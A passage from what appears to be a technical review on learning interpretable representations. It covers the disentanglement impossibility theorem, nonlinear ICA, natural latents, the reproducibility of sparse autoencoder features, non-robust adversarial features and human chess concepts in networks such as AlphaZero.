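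Das and Chaudhari then tested whether the target was worth reaching. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, enforcing it more effectively raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.0%. Dropping only the requirement that length and direction be independent raised accuracy further, to 81.0%. In an encoder trained with their final version, PolarReg, the length of the representation worked as a measure of confidence. A linear probe was right on 76.7% of all ImageNet validation images, and on 91.8% of the 10% with the longest representations. So the length has a fairly plain meaning, roughly how clear the picture is, and the original target worked against it. Das and Chaudhari also list other variants from 2026 that changed the target, such as to an even spread over a sphere or to distributions near a low-dimensional region. The latter is close to the old manifold prior.

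Early evidence on the older priors was mixed. Bengio's 2013 overview describes a network trained on unlabelled Amazon reviews in which some units responded to the type of product and others to whether the customer was pleased, though the separation was never perfect. It also describes an artificial image task on which every standard method failed until researchers supplied inputs with the factors already separated. Training first on unlabelled images did not separate the factors well enough, even in a convolutional network, whose structure builds in spatial coherence.

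## Theory: when a learner can recover the factors people would name

Researchers hoped that the ten priors would help a learner disentangle the factors of variation. Disentanglement has no agreed formal definition, but the usual idea, as given in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), is that a change in one underlying factor should change one feature of the representation. In a disentangled representation of portrait photographs, dimming the lamp would change the feature for lighting but not the features for head angle or identity.

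Disentanglement is different from invariance. An invariant feature doesn't change when some factor changes, so it discards the information about that factor. A face-recognition system can ignore lighting because a person's identity doesn't depend on it. But someone who wants to sort the same photographs by time of day needs the lighting, and can't use an encoder trained to ignore it. A disentangled encoder keeps lighting and identity in separate features, so each user can take the one they need. This makes disentanglement the safer goal when nobody knows the downstream tasks yet.

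### The impossibility theorem

Theorists usually assume that data arise in two steps. First, each factor takes a random value independently of the others, so the probability density of z = (z1, …, zd) is the product p(z1)·…·p(zd). Then some process turns these values into an observation x, such as a picture. The learner receives only the observations. The factors are identifiable if the observations and the stated assumptions determine them, up to harmless changes such as reordering.

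Take pictures of a single disc that vary only in the disc's size s and brightness b. Suppose that both are independent standard normals, meaning that they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other quantities:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

Large bright discs have a high u, and large dim discs have a high v. Both quantities have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly Gaussian quantities with zero covariance are independent, so u and v are also independent standard normals. This also follows from the joint density, which depends only on s² + b² = u² + v².

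Two different programs could draw the discs. The first picks s and b at random and draws the disc. The second picks u and v at random, computes s = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, and draws the disc from those values. In the second program, raising u by 1 increases both size and brightness by about 0.71. An encoder that outputs s and b is disentangled with respect to the first program and entangled with respect to the second. Both programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so more pictures wouldn't show which program drew them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even infinite data would not help.

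Locatello and colleagues proved that this happens with any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, whether or not they are Gaussian. There are always infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

- The remixed factors f(z) have the same distribution as the original ones: P(f(z) ≤ a) = P(z ≤ a) for every a.
- Every new coordinate depends on every old one: ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

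The proof converts other distributions into the Gaussian case. It replaces each factor's value with its percentile, and each percentile with the value at that percentile on a standard bell curve. It then rotates or reflects the result so that all coordinates mix, and undoes the first two steps. For example, a disc at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness has bell-curve values of 1 and 0. Mixing them as above gives 0.71 and 0.71, which puts the disc at the 76th percentile on both new coordinates. Other angles of rotation give other remixings, so there are infinitely many.

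The problem is older than deep learning. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from a mixture, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, trace the difficulty with nonlinear mixtures to work by Darmois in the 1950s. Any set of measurements can be made independent by replacing the first with its percentile and each later one with its percentile among cases that have the same earlier measurements. A learner that looks only for independence could therefore return the top-left pixel of a photograph as one of the world's underlying factors, which is absurd.

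Independence is enough for a learner to recover the sources if the mixture is linear and at most one source is Gaussian. Suppose two independent sources, s and b, are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever the sum is 2 or −2, the difference must be 0. A learner can therefore reject the sum and difference as the true factors. If the mixture may be nonlinear, independence is no longer enough to identify the sources.

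Variational autoencoders usually assume independent Gaussian factors, which makes rotations of those factors impossible to detect. Hyvärinen and colleagues compare these models to a nonlinear version of principal component analysis. The models can find the low-dimensional surface on which the data lie, but no single number in the representation is guaranteed to be meaningful.

The theorem rules out recovery without assumptions, but real data may have structure that a learner can exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that assumptions have to hold in two places. The learner needs a preference that picks out one of the equivalent descriptions, and the data must be such that the preferred description is the true one. (They also trained more than 12,000 models to see how far the usual preferences get in practice.)

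### Time and other side information

A learner can tell the two descriptions of the discs apart if conditions change over time. Suppose the discs vary more in size on Tuesdays, so that s has variance 4 while b still has variance 1. On Tuesdays u and v then have covariance (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, although s and b still are. A learner that requires independence on each day separately can reject u and v.

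*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) turned this idea into a general theorem about smooth one-to-one mixtures. The theorem assumes the learner also observes an auxiliary variable, such as the time, the previous frame of a film, a class label or the sound that goes with a picture. The factors may all depend on this variable but must be independent of each other once its value is known.

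Their most demanding condition is that the auxiliary variable affects the factors strongly and in diverse ways. With n factors, the variable must take at least 2n + 1 values whose effects differ in a precise sense, so two factors require five values. Gaussian factors whose mean and variance change are too simple for the main theorem. In such cases the method may leave a linear mixture of the factors, which linear ICA can sometimes undo.

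If the conditions hold, the method recovers each factor up to a one-to-one transformation of that factor alone. For example, it might return the cube of a disc's size, or its negative, but not a mixture of size and brightness.

To recover the factors, a network is trained to tell real pairs of an input and an auxiliary-variable value from shuffled ones. It computes several features of the input, scores each one using only that feature and the auxiliary variable, and adds up the scores. With enough data, the features that best separate real pairs from shuffled ones are the factors. For a time series, the network can compare consecutive moments with randomly paired ones, much as other encoders learn from two views of a photograph. In a demonstration by Hyvärinen and colleagues, this method recovered four signals from a nonlinear mixture, while a variational autoencoder left them mixed.

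These guarantees hold only as the number of examples tends to infinity. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that they therefore give practitioners no guidance on how much data is needed. The proofs also assume that training finds the best network instead of getting stuck at a worse one.

Another restriction is that real factors often influence each other, as weather influences traffic. Causal representation learning tries to recover such factors. According to *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026), many of its methods use interventions (deliberate changes to particular factors), data collected over time, or both.

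### Pairs that differ in few factors

A learner can also use pairs of pictures that have some factors in common. Two discs of equal brightness and different sizes differ in s but not in b, and they differ in both u and v. If the learner prefers descriptions in which few features change within a pair, it will choose size and brightness.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) describes how such pairs might arise. One picture has random values for all factors. The other keeps some of these values and gets new ones for the remaining factors. The learner does not need to be told which factors stayed the same. Consecutive camera images from a robot that moves one object come close to this, although other things may change too. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) uses the same model of pairs and adds the assumption that the number of differing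 factors is constant, but it also offers a strategy for when that number varies.

The pairs have to be varied enough. If large discs in the second picture were always brighter too, no pair would distinguish size from brightness, and nothing in the data would lead the learner to give them separate features.

People can help more directly by labelling some of the factors, pairing examples that match in a chosen factor, or ranking pairs by a chosen factor. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) analyses when these kinds of help guarantee disentanglement. Someone who ranks portraits by age already has the concept of age, so the resulting feature comes with a name, unlike a feature learned from pairs of film frames.

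### Sparsity

Sparsity can also rule out mixtures. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) study how much a learner can recover without linear mixing or side information. They use the same kind of sparsity as DSReg, favouring few links between factors and measurements. They avoid stronger assumptions because people can rarely verify them, and most guarantees fail if those assumptions are even slightly wrong.

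Suppose there are several microphones in a kitchen and several in a bedroom. Traffic noise reaches both rooms, the fridge is audible only in the kitchen, and a clock and a cat are audible only in the bedroom. Under the theorem's conditions, the learner can separate the traffic, the fridge and the bedroom sounds, but the clock and the cat may remain mixed with each other. With three rooms, there are up to seven groups of sources, depending on which rooms they reach. If these patterns are sufficiently diverse, the learner can separate every source. The only addition needed in training is a penalty that favours few links.

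The other kind of sparsity is the one behind sparse autoencoders. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the linear representation hypothesis, which describes a language model's representation of a text x as a weighted sum of feature directions:

f(x) = z1(x)a1 + z2(x)a2 + … + zM(x)aM

There are more features than dimensions, as in superposition, but each text has at most K nonzero weights, and no weight is negative. The directions must differ enough that two different sparse descriptions never produce the same representation. The texts must also include every combination of K features, with enough variation in those features' strengths.

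Earlier theorems had shown that under such conditions no other dictionary with the same M and K fits the representations exactly. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theorem also covers dictionaries of other sizes. It shows that no exact dictionary can describe every text with fewer than K features, and that any exact dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K features for some text.

They explain this with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person needs to describe a tree on its own, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Mixing size and brightness in the Gaussian example didn't make descriptions longer in this way, so the learner couldn't detect the mixing.

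An SAE's dictionary usually has fewer entries than there are features, and SAEs reconstruct only approximately. Peng and colleagues prove that a smaller dictionary still recovers the most common features if the sparsity is set correctly and features do not always occur together. For a dictionary with m entries, the guarantee covers every feature whose frequency is at least some constant times the total frequency of all features beyond the m most common. But if frequencies are inversely proportional to the square of the rank, a dictionary a hundred times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many features, though it recovered many more in simulations.

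The theory predicts that SAEs of different sizes share many features. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that represent texts, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry SAEs had a close match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

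This is evidence that many SAE features are stable. Earlier work had given reasons to doubt that, because even SAEs that differ only in their random starting point can learn different features. It is weaker evidence that the stable features are the model's own, because all the SAEs have the same basic design and their features could also match because of shared errors.

Peng and colleagues call it "quite amazing" that people can understand features from SAEs. One of their hypotheses is that people, like SAEs, describe the world with a few concepts at a time, and that this pushes people and machines towards the same concepts. Linguists have a list of concepts that essentially all languages have words for, including "river", "sky" and "to drink".

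### Natural abstractions and natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture from AI alignment research associated with John Wentworth, is a broader version of this idea. According to the hypothesis, the structure of the world favours certain concepts, so many different minds that learn to predict the world should arrive at roughly the same concepts, including many that people have words for. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a narrower result about when one agent's concepts can be translated into another's.

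Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X1 and X2. They may explain these predictions with different hidden variables, called latents. A latent might be the temperature of a gas, with X1 and X2 standing for the exact states of two separate portions of it. Wentworth and Lorell define two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X1 gives no further information about X2. Two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium are roughly independent given the temperature.
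- **Redundancy:** X1 alone determines the latent, and so does X2 alone. A thermometer in either portion shows the same temperature.

A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. Suppose Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. By the theorem, Alice is guaranteed to be able to compute her latent from Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

A natural latent is sufficient because Bob's latent must capture all the information X1 and X2 carry about each other. Alice can compute her latent from either part alone, so it belongs to this shared information, and Bob's latent must determine it. A natural latent is also necessary because Bob might use X1 itself as his latent. This satisfies mediation, since X2 adds nothing about X1 once X1 is known. Alice's latent must therefore be computable from X1 alone and, by the same argument, from X2 alone.

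The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Given the second batch, the average uncertainty about the majority in the first is only 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias is uncertain about that majority by at most about 0.12 bits.

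This is a strong guarantee about translation, but it doesn't solve the problem with the discs. If both halves of a picture reveal the disc's size and brightness, the pair (s, b) may be a natural latent, but if so, the pair (u, v) is one too, because each pair determines the other. The theorem establishes which information Alice and Bob share, but not how to divide it into separate concepts. To divide it, they would need other observations, such as two discs of different sizes under the same lamp, which have only brightness in common.

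Natural latents also don't always exist. The heights of two brothers are correlated, but nobody can work out their shared genes from either brother's height. An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts of the world satisfy some exact constraint and are otherwise independent. Approximate natural latents are more common, but the guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

Another objection is to the assumption that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same parts, since a person and a neural network may do neither. Even if they do both, translating between their latents could be too complicated for anyone to carry out. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

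The theorem also doesn't prove that minds will converge on natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell expect them to, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that carries all the information that two parts of the world share, which gives a system with limited capacity a reason to use it. They also cite evidence that concepts converge. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the relevant concepts. Different neural networks also seem to develop similar representations, which is part of the basis for the Platonic representation hypothesis.

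### From an identified factor to a word

Even a learner that recovers the true factors may not recover anything that people can name. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, distinguish the factors that generate the data from the concepts a particular person uses to describe them. Most people know nothing about the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, but they know what "red" means, although redness is an effect of those processes. Concepts also vary from person to person. A doctor may need an explanation that uses terms like "intraepithelial", which would be gibberish to a patient.

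Marconato and colleagues propose a test of whether a person can transfer names from their own concepts to a machine's features. The person gets a knob for each concept, turns each knob, and watches how the features change. If one feature responds to the "size" knob and to no other, the person can call that feature "size". This requires disentanglement, which isn't enough on its own because the feature could run through the possible sizes in a scrambled order. So they also require that the feature's average value only rise or only fall as the knob turns in one direction.

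The auxiliary-variable theorem of Hyvärinen and colleagues meets this extra requirement for factors that vary continuously, because a smooth one-to-one function of a single number either always rises or always falls. But the person must also have a concept of the factor. The 2023 review of nonlinear ICA describes features learned from the brain recordings of 652 people. These features helped a classifier detect when members of another group of 24 people were meditating, but the review warns that the network that computes them is hard to interpret.

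Training on people's labels gives features names from the start, but the names can mislead. Marconato and colleagues describe an encoder that learns from labels for the shape and size of small figures, all in the centre of the picture. When the figures later appear near the corners, the "shape" and "size" features can also carry information about position. Anyone who assumes the features carry only what their names describe will misunderstand a prediction that depends on them.

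People can also name a factor too readily. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes a 1984 complaint by the statistician Brian Everitt about factor analysis, a linear method for finding hidden variables. Everitt said that researchers who use it tend to name the factors and then treat them as real. He argued that if "verbal ability" is whatever certain tests have in common, the name is only shorthand for the correlations between the tests. He still thought such variables could help a scientist who already had a theory for them to represent.

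When people lack a word for a factor, they may still develop one later. Marconato and colleagues point out that people had to develop a science to identify and describe the processes that ripen an apple.

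## Experiments on machines alone

The theorems establish what a learner can recover if its assumptions hold, but not whether recovering it is useful. Researchers can test that without human participants by giving machines representations whose factors are separated to different degrees and comparing how well the machines predict. They can also check whether a machine that predicts well relies on features people would recognise. Neither kind of experiment can show that anyone understands a feature.

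### The 12,000-model study

After proving that unlabelled data alone cannot reveal the true factors, Locatello and colleagues tested how well the popular methods worked in practice. They used seven image datasets for which they knew every factor. In one, dSprites, a simple shape varies in kind, size, orientation and position. Three others were versions of dSprites with random colours, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream* in the background.

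"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" compares six variants of the variational autoencoder, each with a change to the loss meant to encourage disentanglement. Each variant was trained on seven datasets, with six strengths of this change and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. The seeds determine the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. Every model had the same network design and a representation of ten numbers.

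The experiments used six measures of disentanglement to score the representations. One holds a single factor fixed, varies the others, and tests whether a simple classifier can identify the fixed factor from the representations. Another finds the two features that carry the most information about a factor and measures how much more the first carries than the second. This difference should be large if each factor has its own feature.

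The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in these scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the other 41% came from the seed. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Good runs are also hard to recognise without labels, because all six measures require knowledge of the true factors. Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably pick out the disentangled models. Locatello and colleagues also tested whether settings chosen in one situation could be reused in another. With the same collection and measure but a new seed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly picked model in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a randomly chosen collection, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when the measure was randomly chosen too.

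Locatello and colleagues then tested the claim that disentanglement lets a predictor learn from fewer examples. They trained predictors to recover the true factors from each model's representation, then divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. The researchers warned against reading too much into this, because the methods had not reliably produced disentangled representations.

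Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) published a longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which expanded it to 14,000 models and eight collections. They reached the same conclusions and added that what counts as disentangled differs systematically from one measure to another.

### Why a harder task gave a different answer

Machines did learn faster from disentangled representations in an experiment by van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, including Locatello, in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019). The task resembles Raven's matrices, a puzzle used in intelligence tests. The machine gets a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with the last one missing and has to choose it from six candidates. Between one and three factors, such as the object's colour, stay the same within each row, and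 the right answer continues that pattern. The researchers trained 360 encoders on single pictures, then trained ten puzzle-solving networks on the output of each encoder, 3,600 in all.

Early in training, networks solved more puzzles if their encoders had high disentanglement scores. The encoder's reconstruction error, which reflects how much information the representation holds, predicted success much less well. By the end of training, the link with disentanglement had faded and reconstruction error was the better predictor. The link was strong up to about 20,000 training steps, so "early" still covers as many as 640,000 puzzles, at 32 new puzzles per step.

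The discs from the impossibility theorem suggest why separate features help with such puzzles. Suppose the three discs in a row have the same brightness b but different sizes s. If one feature stands for size and another for brightness, the brightness feature is constant across the row. In the mixed representation, u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2 both change from disc to disc, and the network has to learn that their difference stays the same, which it can do with enough puzzles. The measures that best predicted success were those that hold one factor fixed and vary the rest, and van Steenkiste and colleagues point out that this is close to what comparing two pictures requires.

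Predicting a single factor is simpler. A linear predictor can compute brightness from either representation with one weighted sum, so separation helps it little. The ratio used in the 12,000-model study, accuracy after 100 examples divided by accuracy after 10,000, may also have hidden some gains. If separation raised the first accuracy from 40% to 44% and the second from 80% to 88%, the ratio would stay at 0.5.

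*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* repeated the puzzle experiment with encoders trained on pairs of pictures that share some factors. Encoders with a lower reconstruction loss on such pairs led to better puzzle-solving, but again only when the solver had seen few puzzles. The loss also makes it easier to choose a model, because it can be calculated from pairs without labels.

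The remaining benefit of separate factors is therefore modest. They can speed up learning when a task requires comparing inputs factor by factor, but enough training makes up for their absence. The evidence comes from small and mostly artificial pictures. Dittadi (2023), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*, criticised the field for relying on toy data and rarely testing how well predictors work under new conditions, and moved the experiments to robotic data and tasks.

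### Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features twice

Researchers can't calculate any of these disentanglement scores for a large language model because nobody has a list of the true factors behind its representations. But they can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) twice, with different random seeds, and check whether it learns the same features. If those features were simply the language model's own, the seed should hardly affect them.

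Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both its directions were within about 45 degrees of the partner's (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). This limit is generous because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

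Only 42% of the 32,768 entries were shared. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 entries trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B. When nine dictionaries were trained on the small model with different seeds, about 35% of the entries in one dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. The older design that penalizes large scores produced more stable features than the design that keeps only the K largest scores.

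Many of the unshared entries were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test of how well it predicted where the entry was active. So an entry with a good description may still not turn up in a second run. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE divides up a representation in a way that is useful in practice, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of what the model uses.

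Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, later trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 entries each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many entries came back nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The 75% isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because the model, the dictionary size and the criterion all differ.

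The unstable entries contributed little to the model. Because they were active less often than the stable ones, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Even then, removing the unstable entries damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. The unstable entries also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable entries.

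Taken together, however, the unstable entries from one run occupied much the same region of the representation space as those from another, so they weren't just noise. Similarly, two learners could find the same plane containing a disc's size and brightness but use different axes in it. The runs find the same information and divide it up differently, which is harmless for reconstruction but a problem for anyone who wants to name the parts.

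Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion for shared entries. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google:

| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, keeping only the largest scores | Shared with the reference, penalizing large scores |
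|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but most of the individual features were still different. Automated interpretability scores did not rise steadily with more data, and in several settings the SAEs trained on less data scored higher. Two runs on the full 500 million tokens might also disagree, so a shortage of data may not explain all the missing matches. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicitly checking reproducibility whenever researchers treat single features as scientific objects.

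Some researchers now try to train for stability directly. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same comparison across seeds to evaluate SAEs trained with a penalty on their weights. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard SAE, so at least in GPT-2, stability came with little loss of accuracy.

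### Patterns that predict well but that people do not see

A feature can be stable and useful even if no person would notice it. The best-known evidence comes from adversarial examples, inputs with changes too small for people to see that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these examples arise from real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had regarded them as flaws in the classifier.

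For a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

The feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an adversary is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

The shape of a dog's ears would be a robust feature, because nobody can alter it without visibly changing the picture. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels might predict "dog" equally well, but an adversary could reverse it without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards each feature in proportion to how well it predicts.

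To test whether such fragile patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks entirely mislabelled:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier answers "cat".
3. Label the result "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Do this for the whole collection and train a new classifier on the result.
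5. Test the new classifier on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In one version, they chose the new class at random, so that visible features said almost nothing about the label. In the other, every class had a fixed substitute. If all dogs carried the label "cat", a classifier that learned from visible features would call ordinary dogs cats. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary photographs, from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from a simplified version of ImageNet:

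| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed substitute class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The new classifiers must have learned something that also holds for ordinary photographs. It can't have been what people see in the training pictures, especially not in the version with fixed substitutes.

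The argument has limits, some of which Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Gabriel Goh showed that a little visible information leaks into the version with random classes, enough to explain a small part of the accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which no classifier could learn anything useful, so some adversarial examples are mere flaws. People may also perceive the patterns to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people matched the machine's labels well above chance, though its adversarial images were made in two other ways.

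Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) posed a stronger challenge in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They argued that a truly useful feature should help under several kinds of training, as ordinary photographs do. They made one set of images with only the robust features of a classifier trained with labels, and another with only the non-robust ones. They then trained encoders on each set in four ways, three of them without labels, and tested the encoders with linear probes.

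On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, an encoder trained with labels on the non-robust set reached 65% of the accuracy it reached when trained on ordinary photographs. With the robust set, it reached 88%. When the encoder instead learned to remove noise from images, these figures fell to 14% and 86%. Li and colleagues concluded that the non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

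That narrows the earlier result but doesn't overturn it. The patterns predict the classes of ordinary photographs, and classifiers trained with labels learn them. But Li and colleagues extracted the patterns from such classifiers, so the experiment doesn't rule out that other encoders have invisible patterns of their own. They also found that adversarial examples made for one kind of training seldom fool networks trained in another way, which would fit with each kind of training producing its own patterns.

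Ilyas and colleagues draw a conclusion about interpretability that still holds for any model that uses such features. An explanation that mentions only ears and tails will be easy to follow but will leave out part of what determined the answer. They think that training a model to be both robust and interpretable will require human priors.

### Human concepts in chess networks

Image classifiers learn categories that people chose, so finding human concepts inside them would not be surprising. Chess allows a cleaner test, because DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself. With the help of search, it plays better than any person.

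In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used linear probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. The concepts ranged from whether there is a passed pawn (a pawn that no enemy pawn can stop) to how freely the pieces can move and who is winning. Chess engines contain formulas for many of these concepts, so the researchers could label huge numbers of positions automatically.

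Using probes, McGrath and colleagues could read many human chess concepts more accurately from AlphaZero's internal layers than from its input, so the network had computed something relevant to them. The concepts also developed similarly in a second training run. When the researchers used human concepts to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of positions, the number and value of the pieces dominated early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later. This is strong evidence that self-play can lead a machine towards concepts that players have named. But the probes recovered the concepts incompletely, and the researchers stress that the probes show only correlation, so they cannot establish whether AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves.

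*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion about a different network, a 270-million-parameter model that plays at grandmaster level without search. The researchers trained probes to recognise six strategic themes, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a pawn protects a knight deep in enemy territory). In the early layers, the best probes were right up to about 85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50% and 65%, where 50% is what guessing would achieve.

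Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorized openings useless. When they trained the best probe on ordinary chess and tested it on Chess960, its accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They take this as a sign that the network relies on memorized patterns. They also interpret the fall in accuracy with depth as a sign that the network's representations become "alien" as it approaches a decision.

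The measurements may have less dramatic explanations. In an image classifier, probes improve with depth because they predict the same label the network is trained to produce. The chess network's final output concerns the strength of moves, so its last layers don't need to keep "knight outpost" in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Earlier layers may already have used the concept. Two of the three probes also used only the token for the chosen move, so they would miss anything stored in other tokens. The third used all tokens but was less accurate overall.

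The high scores in the early layers may also overstate how much strategy those layers represent. One theme was the advance of the pawns on the king's side, which a probe may be able to identify almost entirely from the squares named in the move. Chess960 supplied only 40 positions per theme, very few for training a probe on 1,024 numbers, which could explain why probes trained on Chess960 alone often did worst.

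The two studies are compatible, since they used different networks, concepts and probes, and both found human concepts at some depth. Neither shows how much the networks' playing strength depends on those concepts. AlphaZero also had knowledge that players had not named, which researchers later tested by teaching some of it to grandmasters.

### The same output from a different organisation

Probes test for one concept at a time and can miss how a network organises its concepts. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can perform perfectly and still be badly organised inside. They call a representation fractured if it handles one concept in several disconnected pieces, such as one mechanism for arithmetic in physics problems and another for arithmetic in calculus. They call it entangled if behaviours that should be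 independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated portrait also changes the leaves in the background. They compare such a network to spaghetti code, which is full of copied fragments and special cases.

The experiments tested the idea on networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network takes the coordinates of a single pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture. Each neuron also has a value for every pixel, so it can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

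Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. These networks began small and grew over many generations. Kumar and colleagues took one that draws a skull and rewrote it as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained another network conventionally to draw the same skull.

The Picbreeder and conventionally trained networks produce matching outputs, but their neurons look very different. For example, a network can compute the distance from the vertical midline once and build both eye sockets of a skull from it, so a change to the socket rule alters both. If it instead has separate rules for the left and right sockets that happen to agree, changing one makes the skull lopsided. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights, the Picbreeder networks were far better at changing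 a whole concept coherently, while the conventionally trained networks had fractured and entangled representations.

This shows that equal outputs can come from very different internal organisation. It is much less certain how often this happens in large models. Kumar and colleagues describe their work as a position paper in a toy domain and offer the skull network only as an analogy for a language model. They don't claim that conventional training always has this effect, and they suspect that pursuing a single fixed goal may contribute more than the training algorithm. The comparison also changes several things at once, because the evolved networks grew gradually, produced many other pictures along the way, and survived because people chose them. Any of these differences might have favoured parts that people find meaningful.

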